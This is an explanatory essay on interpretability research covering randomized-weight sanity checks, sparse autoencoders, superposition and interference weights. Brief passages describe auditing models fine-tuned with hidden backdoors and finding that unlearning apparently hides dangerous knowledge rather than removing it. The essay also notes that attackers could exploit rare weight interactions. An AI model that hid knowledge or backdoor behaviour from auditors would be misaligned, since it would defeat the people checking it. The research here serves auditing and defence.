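An explanation of what a network has learned should no longer fit the network if its learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. They found that some popular kinds of map hardly changed after they randomized the weights.

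Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the problem is much wider. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard statistical analysis picked out spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it compared a huge number of spots without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues list several interpretability methods, including some that rely on causal interventions, that can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

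One method on their list is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers describe and score these features much as they do neurons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used the trained models, copies with random weights, and a control in which each occurrence of a token received fresh random noise instead of its usual vector.

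A language model then wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. In the scoring test, called fuzzing, a judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and uses the description to decide whether those tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5.

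This result occurs because a random network still turns the same token into the same starting vector each time, and its layers preserve much of that pattern. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that fires on one particular word, and "fires on this word" correctly describes it. The control has no such pattern, so its features are hard to describe.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many distinct tokens activate each feature. In trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract things. In random models, features at every depth mostly stay tied to one or a few tokens. The average description score does not capture this effect of training.

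Two earlier studies did find differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that description scores separated the two, but their transformers had only one layer. Heap and colleagues also saw low scores for the random versions of small models, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from text because a useful idea, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way a particular word is.

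In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of whether features can be used to edit particular facts. In one version, however, each feature's direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This leaves considerable freedom, because the feature's direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the starting one, while two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

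A second experiment by the same team avoids this objection by using artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested reproduced about 71% of the variation in the more realistic version of the data, yet recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can evidently reproduce activations well without finding the features that produced them.

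All of this concerns autoencoder features, and neurons might do better, as they did against random mixtures in Network Dissection. A good test would be to run Goodfire's tests on a copy of its Qwen model with random weights. If the random copy also scored high, high scores alone would not be evidence that the descriptions explain what the model learned, though the original descriptions could still be true.

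### Hundreds of thousands of neurons per token

Even when both columns of the list are right, someone still has to combine the neurons' contributions. inneratom-ai tried to measure how many neurons this involves by extending Goodfire's test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It kept the test's 2.9% limit on the rise in loss.

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token still rises about twentyfold. In all four families of models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, the share falls while the number rises, though the size of these changes varies widely.

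| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one description per second, a reader would need more than three days to read the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons for a single token. The descriptions would also have to account for how neurons affect one another, and 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. Most of these pairs probably don't interact in any important way, but a reader can't tell from the list which ones do.

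The study is an unreviewed forum post, the group's first on LessWrong, so its exact numbers need caution. Its basic finding deserves more trust, because the method is simple, the models are public, and the number of neurons needed rises with model size in every family that doesn't use mixture-of-experts. The measure probably exaggerates this rise, because larger models usually already have a lower loss, so a 2.9% limit allows them a smaller absolute increase. Choosing neurons by activation strength is also crude, since a weak activation with a long output vector can matter more than a strong one with a short vector. A better selection might need far fewer neurons.

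The count also covers everything that goes into predicting a token, and a narrower question can involve far fewer neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. That is a manageable number, but it explains only one point of grammar.

Another way to handle the large number of neurons is to describe them in groups instead of one at a time. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) presents a method that splits an MLP layer's activations into combinations of neurons that fire together. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these combinations steered models better than sparse autoencoder features did. Related features also reused some of the same combinations. A list with one entry per neuron leaves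 out these combinations, even if every entry is accurate.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares the neurons of AlexNet, an older image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The most important components scored higher than the most important neurons on two measures of completeness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the network's function. People in a user study also found the components easier to interpret.

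It is unclear how far this applies to newer networks. Cammarata blames much of the mess in early image models on their architecture, and AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1. Tigges and colleagues accept that neurons would have been a bad unit of analysis if only clusters or directions had identifiable roles, but argue that neurons in their Qwen model do have them. Both could be right about the networks they studied.

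### Attention layers have no neurons to describe

A list of neuron descriptions covers only the MLP layers. In a transformer with four MLP neurons for each of the d dimensions of the residual stream, each block has 8d² weights in its MLP matrices and 4d² in its attention matrices. Even a perfect list would therefore leave out the attention layers, which hold about a third of these weights.

An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. For the token at position i, a head adds

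Σj Aij · (V·xj)

to the residual stream. Here xj is the stream at position j, and the matrix V contains the weights that determine what the head copies. Aij is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. To get these shares, the head computes a score sij for each earlier token, and for the current one, from both tokens' vectors. It then applies the softmax function:

Aij = exp(sij) / Σk exp(sik)

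The softmax denominator in an attention head sums the exponentiated scores of all the tokens the head can see, so adding one word to a text changes the attention that every other word gets. An MLP neuron's activation is a single number computed from one token's stream, and we can try to predict it from a description of the neuron. How much a head attends from one token to another depends on that pair and on the scores of all the other tokens the head can see.

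Attention also affects when neurons fire. MLP layers process each token separately, so the "John" neuron can respond to an earlier mention of the fourth Gospel only if attention has already brought that information to the current token. A description of when the neuron fires doesn't explain how the information got there.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) offers a partial method for analyzing GPT-2 Small. Some of the model's heads spread their attention widely, largely regardless of what the words are. For these heads, the softmax denominator stays close to its average, so a fixed number can replace it. Several heads can then be combined into a simple weighted sum of the surrounding text. This approximation revealed first-layer neurons that respond to properties of the context, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

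The approximation works because these heads mostly ignore content, so it would not work for a head that searches for one particular earlier word. A first-layer neuron also has only one attention layer before it, while a neuron in a later layer receives information that many heads have already moved, some of it several times.

### Inputs outside the sample

A neuron description that holds on all of 10,000 random passages could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, fail on 0.03% of such passages, or 300,000 in a billion. This figure doesn't measure the danger from an attacker, who is much more likely to find a failure by searching for one than by sampling at random.

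The weights determine a neuron's activation even on inputs where its description is wrong. In the two-neuron network, h2 is described as "both inputs are on", but it has an activation of 2 when x1 is 3 and x2 is 0. Anyone who has the weights can calculate this without having seen the input before.

testingthewaters proposes a useful standard for unfamiliar inputs: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt would. On ordinary text, this is easy to overlook. If a passage is about the Titanic, a reader can guess that the next word may be "ship" without knowing anything about neurons. With a "glitch token", a rare string that sends a model into bizarre behaviour, the prompt gives the reader almost no help, and an explanation has to earn its keep.

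Comparing weights can help find behaviour that no sample of text would trigger. Shone and Dunlap studied models given extra training to instil hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which stay inactive until a particular trigger appears. By comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, they looked for the neurons behind the new behaviour and built auditing methods that find it from the weights. These methods can only be used when the auditor has the original model.

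The same approach cast doubt on "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In an ordinary test, such a model would appear to have forgotten the facts even though they were still in its weights.

### What the same methods found in a microprocessor

It is difficult to judge how much neuron descriptions miss when nobody knows the correct explanation of the network. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already photographed a chip of this design and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors, so Jonas and Kording could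 record or disable any of them in a simulator. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

They began by removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games and not for others. These transistors have simple, general functions, such as helping to add two numbers, and we can learn little about those functions from which games they affect. A neuroscientist might still conclude that some were "Donkey Kong transistors".

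Jonas and Kording also measured how each transistor's activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, which is close to describing a neuron by what makes it fire. A few transistors showed strong, tidy responses to brightness. None of the five they present is directly related to the pixel's brightness, and the pattern probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

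More elaborate methods gave mixed results. One statistical analysis tested which parts of the chip influence others. It correctly found that the registers, where the chip keeps the numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip ran the game Pitfall. Another method compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns and recovered the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. Finding these signals does not explain how the chip computes.

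None of the analyses produced the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out by changing the contents of its registers. The circuits for each step are built from logic gates, which consist of a few transistors apiece. This explanation mostly ignores individual transistors, and a better description of each one would not have led to it.

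The comparison between a processor and a language model has limits. A processor can run any program, and the game is stored in memory outside the chip, so there is no reason to expect a transistor for Donkey Kong. A language model's weights contain both the machinery and what the model has learned, which makes a neuron for French text or the Titanic much more plausible. Adding a neuron's output to the residual stream also steers the model in the expected direction, while a similar test on the brightness-tuned transistors would surely fail. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from a processor to a brain.

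They also studied only how each game started, because the simulator was too slow to play the games for long, and starting a game involves many functions at once. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one addition. This kind of control is much easier with a language model, because a researcher can run two prompts that differ in one word and compare all of the model's internal activity.

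## Superposition and the weights that carry no function

Every unit in a transformer writes to the residual stream and every later unit reads from it, so almost any two units in different layers have a direct connection of some strength. A transformer therefore has no wiring map like the 6502 chip's, which shows the transistors that can affect each other directly. Many of the transformer's connections do nothing useful and are a by-product of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

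### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in networks small enough to analyse on paper. Such a network takes in a list x of n feature values, compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the smaller space. Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, reads each feature back by measuring how far h points in that feature's direction. The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between pairs of directions. A direction of length 1 has an overlap of 1 with itself, and two directions at right angles have an overlap of 0. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′.

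A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but the network can still represent three features by spacing their directions 120° apart. Each pair then overlaps by cos 120°, which is −0.5. The table shows how this network processes four inputs when the bias b is zero.

| x | WᵀWx | x′, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
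| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it is on by itself, because the overlaps are negative and ReLU replaces them with zero. When two features are on equally, the network recovers each at half strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, the weaker one is lost. When all three are on equally, the network recovers none of them.

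Elhage and colleagues also define how much of a dimension each feature gets. They divide the squared length of the feature's direction by the sum of every feature's squared overlap with that direction, including its own. In the triangle, each of the three features gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension.

### Why the overlap pays when features are rare

The alternative to the triangle is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third. Which is better depends on how often the features are on. In the toy data, each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others, and a feature that is on takes a random value between 0 and 1. If all three features are equally important, the average losses work out as

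third feature dropped: p/3 − p²/4

triangle: 3p²/8 + p³/8

Dropping a feature causes an error every time that feature is on, so the loss grows roughly in proportion to p, the probability that each feature is on. The triangle makes errors only when at least two features are on at once, which happens with probability roughly proportional to p² when p is small. When every feature is always on, the triangle's loss is 0.5, compared with 0.083 for dropping one feature. The losses are equal when each feature is on about 49% of the time. At 5%, the triangle's loss is 0.00095, about 17 times lower than the 0.016 for dropping one.

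Other arrangements can also reduce the loss. If two of the three features point in opposite directions and the third has its own dimension, the loss is p²/3, slightly less than the triangle's. When Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 features and 30 dimensions, such opposite pairs were common over a wide range of sparsity. Five features in two dimensions can form a pentagon, in which neighbours overlap by +0.31. ReLU alone doesn't remove a positive overlap, but a negative bias can push it below zero first.

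All of this depends on ReLU. Without it, the −0.5s remain in the output as errors even when only one feature is on. Elhage and colleagues note that representing more features than there are dimensions is then never beneficial.

Features of language seem to be rare enough for superposition, since most passages don't mention the Titanic or contain French. They also seem to be numerous enough, though the argument for this is indirect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an autoencoder that found 13 million features in one of its Claude models, including features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco. The model also had information about individual coffee shops and street corners, of which there must be at least a hundred per neighbourhood. Chris Olah, who wrote the note, concluded that the model probably has at least a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder found. That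 would be more than a billion features in a stream with at most tens of thousands of dimensions.

The estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. A model could instead represent a shop by combining features for coffee, the neighbourhood and parts of the name, which would require far fewer features. But even the 13 million features already found greatly outnumber the dimensions.

A more basic doubt is whether features are directions at all. According to Anthropic's note, features in a linear representation must combine by adding their vectors, and a stronger feature must be a longer vector in the same direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different lengths. He also found two vectors that each steer the model towards one task but, when added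 together, steer it towards an unrelated third task.

Hewitt trained these vectors to have such effects, so the model may never produce anything like them on its own. They are still good evidence that its layers can respond to one direction in very different ways. This matters for the weights because the usual calculation of the connection between two units assumes that their effects scale and add. Anthropic's note says that if representations turn out not to be linear in this sense, how to think about weights becomes an open question again.

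### Connections that share the residual stream

Suppose a unit has the output vector w, and a later unit reads the stream through the vector r. The first unit's direct effect on the second one's input sum is its activation multiplied by

v = r·w = r1·w1 + r2·w2 + … + rd·wd

where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. This v is the virtual weight between the two units. The model doesn't store it, but anyone can calculate it by multiplying the weight matrices that lie between them. (Most transformers also rescale the stream before each layer, which changes v by a factor that depends on the input.) Because virtual weights come from weights rather than activations, they are an obvious starting point for an explanation that has to cover every input.

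Two unrelated units should have a virtual weight of zero, but this requires r and w to be exactly at right angles. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reinterprets the earlier toy model to show what happens when there are too few dimensions for this. It treats x as three units in an early layer and x′ as three units in a later one, each of which should copy its partner. Ideally, the connection between partners would be 1 and all others would be 0. The actual virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, so six of the nine connections are −0.5 instead of 0. These six are interference weights, which are useless when one feature is on and harmful when two are. They exist only because three connections share two dimensions.

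In a larger space, the overlaps are smaller but there are many more of them. Two random directions in a d-dimensional space typically overlap by about 1/√d (the root mean square), which is 1/16 in 256 dimensions. If 4,096 units write to a 256-dimensional stream and 4,096 read from it, all in random directions of length 1, they form almost 16.8 million pairs. The largest overlap among them will be near one third, more than five times the typical size, and about 860 pairs will overlap by more than a quarter. The strongest of a single unit's 4,096 connections will usually be about 0.23, and it will mean nothing. A researcher with good descriptions of the two units it connects could easily invent a reason for it.

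The directions aren't random, because training reduces overlaps that raise the loss. But it has little reason to reduce an overlap between two features that never occur together. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two sets of 100 features, with only one set in use at a time. The connections between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. So the largest meaningless connections may be between units that are never active together.

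It couldn't remove all of them anyway. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 virtual weights that passes through 256 dimensions has only about 2 million numbers that can vary independently. Once these are fixed, so are the other 14.7 million. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) named this "weight superposition", and gave a formula for how ideal connections would fit into a smaller matrix:

W ≈ Σij W*ij · (uj ⊗ ui)

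W*ij is the ideal connection between feature i in one layer and feature j in the next. The vectors ui and uj are the directions of the two features, and uj ⊗ ui is the table of all products of their entries. The weight matrix W is the sum of these tables, each multiplied by its W*ij, so each ideal connection is spread over the whole matrix. Reading one connection back from W gives its own value plus a little of every other connection, in proportion to the overlap of the two source directions times the overlap of the two target directions.

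With random directions in 256 dimensions, that product is typically 1/16 × 1/16, or 1/256. An error that small from one other connection hardly matters, but the errors from N connections of equal size add up to about √N/256. The total error is as large as the connection itself when N = 65,536, which is the number of entries in a 256-by-256 matrix, or one ideal connection per entry.

The formula assumes that the small network's weights are a sum of the ideal ones, but Olah and colleagues later came to doubt this. Suppose a network must double two features that lie in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, and neither use of the weight is noise. Adding two ideal weights of 2 would give 4, which is wrong. The useful and useless parts of a weight may therefore be harder to separate than they would be if the weights were a simple sum.

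### A toy model in which size is no guide

Ignoring small weights would solve the problem if interference weights were always small. This nearly works in the first toy model that Olah and colleagues examined, which has 100 features in 20 dimensions. They removed each virtual weight in turn and measured the change in loss, which separates the connections that help from those that don't. They also trained the model twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

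In an earlier study of a real one-layer language model, a feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) had connections to both sensible and senseless tokens, and the sizes of the two kinds of connection overlapped. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues replaced simple copying with a random, mostly empty table of connections and represented 128 features in 16 dimensions. The sizes of useful and useless weights then overlapped too, so no cut-off could separate them.

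An interference weight can be defined in two ways. The first definition is the difference between the observed connection and the ideal one, so a single virtual weight can be partly real and partly interference. The second is a whole virtual weight that doesn't improve the loss. Only the second applies directly to a language model, since nobody has a list of the model's ideal connections, but it requires removing every weight separately. Anthropic has trained dictionaries with tens of millions of features, and ten million features form 100 trillion pairs.

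### Expanding a small transformer into 331 million connections

Toy models can show that interference weights are possible, but their features are artificial and their builders know the right answer. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for them in a transformer trained on real English text and computer code. They kept the model small enough to calculate every virtual weight. It has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and 2.9 million weights in total. It has no rescaling step, so its virtual weights are exactly the same for every input.

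Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features to get more readable units. A transcoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to reproduce a layer's computation rather than its activations. Its output isn't perfect, so they add a correction for each token, which restores the original model's predictions exactly but doesn't belong to any virtual weight.

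Six families of connections then link the inputs, the features, and the output scores. The 5,120 inputs consist of 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text. Each family that involves attention has a separate set of connections for each of the four heads.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input directly to output score | 21.0 million |
| Input directly to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output score | 16.8 million |
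| Input through attention to output score | 83.9 million |
| Input through attention to feature | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, setting how much attention one pays the other | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of weights in the original model. The expansion lists separately the connections that used to share the stream, and the only information it adds comes from the transcoder.

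### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues ask two things about each virtual weight, namely how much it changes the predictions and whether the change is for the better. They call the first quantity effectiveness. Let a be the list of amounts that the weight adds to the output scores on one input, either directly or through later parts of the model, and let p be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the possible next tokens. Then

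effectiveness = ½ · average over inputs of Varp(a)

Varp(a) is the variance of the amounts in a, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. The result approximates the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between the predictions with and without the weight. It is in nats, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. Adding the same amount to every score has an effectiveness of zero because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

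The formula gets simpler for a weight w that affects the score of a single token j:

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s²·pj·(1 − pj)

Here s is the activation of the source, so a large w matters only when the source is active and the target is plausible at the same time. If s is 1, a weight of 2 on a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.000002 nats. A weight of 0.5 on a token with a probability of 20% is a quarter of the size but has an effectiveness of 0.02 nats, ten thousand times as much.

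Helpfulness is the average rise in loss after removing the weight. It is positive for a weight that improves the predictions and negative for one that makes them worse. When the weight affects the score of a single token j, the change in loss on one input is

log(1 − pj·(1 − e^(−s·w))) + s·w (the second term only if j is the correct next token)

For a positive weight, the first term is negative, because removing the weight frees probability for other tokens. The second term is positive, because removing the weight reduces support for j when j is the correct token. A weight is helpful if the second effect is larger on average.

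Effectiveness takes little enough computation that Turner and colleagues calculated it for all 331 million virtual weights, over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes a lot of computation for weights that don't lead straight to an output score. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding even the sign of a weight's average helpfulness requires a lot of text. For the model as a whole, they measured helpfulness on random samples of weights, over a billion tokens.

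### The connection from "IN" to "utions"

The training text includes paper titles in capital letters, and one of them contains the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Three paths contribute to this prediction, but none of them gives "E" its highest score. The direct path from the current token and its position gives the highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP layer to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that gets a fairly high score from all three.

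The largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to an output score is the one to "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. The second term of the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero for this weight, and the weight slightly raises the loss whenever it has an effect.

The connection between the tokens "IN" and "utions" is large, but it has no function. We know exactly what both tokens are, so we can't attribute this to a poor description of a neuron or a badly trained transcoder.

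Training can leave the largest of these weights raising the score of a wrong answer, because a small change in that score may barely affect the loss. When "utions" is a wrong answer, the loss rises with its score at a rate equal to the probability that the model gives it. Other paths already greatly lower the score of "utions" after "IN", so this probability is close to zero, and so is the gradient that would correct the weight. Changing the weight would also mean changing the vector for "IN" or the one for "utions", and both are part of thousands of other connections.

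Sorting the same connections by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also capital letters that could plausibly follow "IN". The effectiveness of "utions" is about a thousandth of that of the top entries.

### Large weights that help and large weights that don't

For the direct connections from "IN", a weight's size is only weakly related to its helpfulness. Size also varies much less than effectiveness. The median virtual weight is about a third as large as the biggest, while the median effectiveness is 10,000 times lower than the highest.

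In other parts of the model, the largest weights are the right ones to read. Turner and colleagues describe a transcoder feature for Chinese text whose strongest connections support the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative connections suppress tokens such as " European". These weights make sense and are helpful. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest connections lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting the connections by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but harmful weights remain mixed with helpful ones.

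Someone could misread the entire mechanism behind a third feature, which fires on line breaks in blocks of code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, which suggests that it tracks how far along the text is. But positions also affect the feature through attention, with the opposite sign, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The direct connection from the line-break token, which one would expect to be strong, is among the weak positive ones.

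The feature gets information from attention about whether the surrounding text is code. Line breaks and spaces get about the same input from attention, but spaces also have strong negative direct connections, which keep the feature off. Ranking by effectiveness put these negative connections and the line break near the top. Even with a good ranking, Turner and colleagues still had to compare the input from attention with the direct input before they could explain the feature.

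To test whether effectiveness is a good guide across the whole model, they measured the helpfulness of 1,111 virtual weights, choosing extra ones from the top of the effectiveness ranking. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful weight. Weights of middling effectiveness included both helpful and harmful ones. Effectiveness is therefore useful for finding the most important connections, but not for identifying which of the others are interference.

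### How many connections are left

If interference weights were all that made the model hard to read, removing them should leave a short list of useful connections. Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and tested the remaining model on new text. The unpruned model has a loss of 3.38 nats.

| Virtual weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
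| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

Removing 70% of the connections barely raises the loss, and removing 85% raises it by about 2%. Removing the smallest weights first works much worse at every stage. But the remaining 15% still amounts to 50 million connections, or 17 for every weight in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the connections, about the size of the original model, the predictions became much worse.

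A better ranking probably wouldn't shorten the list much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which extrapolates to about 158 million in the whole model. Many of these averages are so close to zero that their sign could be due to chance, but even the weights whose helpfulness was statistically clear made up tens of per cent of the sample. The model therefore has many more helpful virtual weights than actual weights.

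Most virtual weights help very little. Keeping about 2.4% of them, or 8 million, would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6%, or 45 million, would preserve 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once could do more damage. Losing a tenth of the total helpfulness could be acceptable to someone who wants a general understanding of the model, but not to someone looking for rare behaviour.

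The case for removing interference weights is also weakest for rare behaviour. Both measures are averages over training text, so a connection scores close to zero if the two features it links are never active together in that text. An attacker can still write a prompt that activates both. Researchers have suggested that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think one can probably ignore these weights when studying whether a model's aims are safe, but they say this claim needs serious scrutiny and they aren't fully convinced of it. A full account of what the model does on every input would have to include the interference weights, because they are as much a part of its computation as the useful ones.

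### The same model in other units

Turner and colleagues think the list is long more because of the units they chose than because of the model. The same computation can need many connections between one set of units and few between another. Suppose that each of 1,000 French tokens makes each of 1,000 other French tokens more likely. Connecting the tokens directly takes a million virtual weights, and all of them may be helpful, so filtering would not remove them. Connecting them through a single unit for "French" takes only 2,000. Turner and colleagues suggest that grouping by language or part of speech might simplify their model in this way.

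The idea is plausible partly because a compact version of the model already exists. The 2.9 million original weights produce all 331 million virtual ones, apart from those that depend on the transcoder. But the original weights pass through 256 dimensions with no obvious meaning, while the virtual weights connect units that people can name. A better set of units would need to be compact and readable, and nobody has yet found one for this model. Turner and colleagues propose their two measures as a test for such a set, since in the right units almost all the weights should be useless or harmful and easy to discard.

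Some of the untidiness may also come from this particular experiment. Training stopped after about 98 million tokens, very little text for a language model, and the loss was still falling. Several transcoder features are polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are too. A better transcoder might shorten the list, but it wouldn't change the direct connections from tokens to output scores, where Turner and colleagues found "IN" and "utions".

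### Whether the neurons are in superposition too

Using this model's 1,024 neurons as the units would have made a transcoder unnecessary, but Turner and colleagues decided against it because MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic. Whether superposition causes this polysemanticity is now in dispute, and Cammarata rejects that explanation outright.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, which requires more features than neurons. For example, two neurons can represent two features x and y by computing x + y and x − y. Both neurons are polysemantic because each responds to both features, but there are as many neurons as features, and one can recover x and y exactly from the sum and difference of the outputs.

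Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. She believes that transformers use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The claim covers well-trained models that are at or near full capacity, because a model with room to spare has no need to compress anything. She gives four reasons:

- Superposition in both places would cause too much noise from interference.
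- The stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
- Correcting the errors would probably cost more than it gained.
- A method that splits a model's weights into separately active pieces found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

The second reason is easy to check with rough numbers. GPT-3 has four neurons per stream dimension in each of its 96 layers, which makes 384 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the attention heads write there as well. A single MLP layer, by contrast, has more neurons than the stream has dimensions. The fourth reason is weaker support, because a method can only count the pieces it finds, and it can easily miss rare ones.

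The case for superposition in neurons rests partly on toy models that use it to compute. Elhage and colleagues trained one that computed the absolute values of more inputs than it had room to represent separately. A later model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces its advantage to noise in the residual stream, which mixed the inputs together in the outputs the model was trained to produce. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. This removes one example of computation in superposition but doesn't rule out others.

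Language models could know more facts than they have neurons, as they seem to, without contradicting Linsefors, because a fact could depend on a pair of neurons or a larger group. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that models usually spread a fact over many neurons. Arora and colleagues add that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, which removes a main reason to prefer autoencoders. Neither result excludes superposition, because a network could store some rare features across many neurons and still produce both results.

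Whether neurons are in superposition affects how much work it takes to read the weights. If they are, researchers must first train a second network to find the features, and any error in that network carries over into the virtual weights. If they aren't, the neurons themselves are the right units, and researchers can calculate the connection between two of them directly from the weights leading out of one and into the other.

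Those connections would still pass through the stream, where Linsefors agrees there is superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons and a stream with 4,096 dimensions. That gives about 100 billion pairs of neurons from different layers. If the neurons' directions were random, the typical overlap within a pair would be 1/64 and the largest would be about 0.11, seven times as large. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the pieces that parameter decomposition finds, because those also interact through the stream. Good descriptions of every neuron would therefore not solve the problem of "IN" and "utions".

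The one-layer model would be a good place to compare neurons with transcoder features. One could replace the 4,096 transcoder features with the 1,024 original neurons, recalculate the effectiveness of every connection, and count how many are needed to keep the rise in loss within the same limit. The neurons would have an advantage because there are fewer of them and they need no correction for each token. If they also needed a smaller share of their connections, and a reader could make sense of those connections, that would be strong evidence for treating neurons as the natural units of this model.

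## Circuits: explanations of single behaviours

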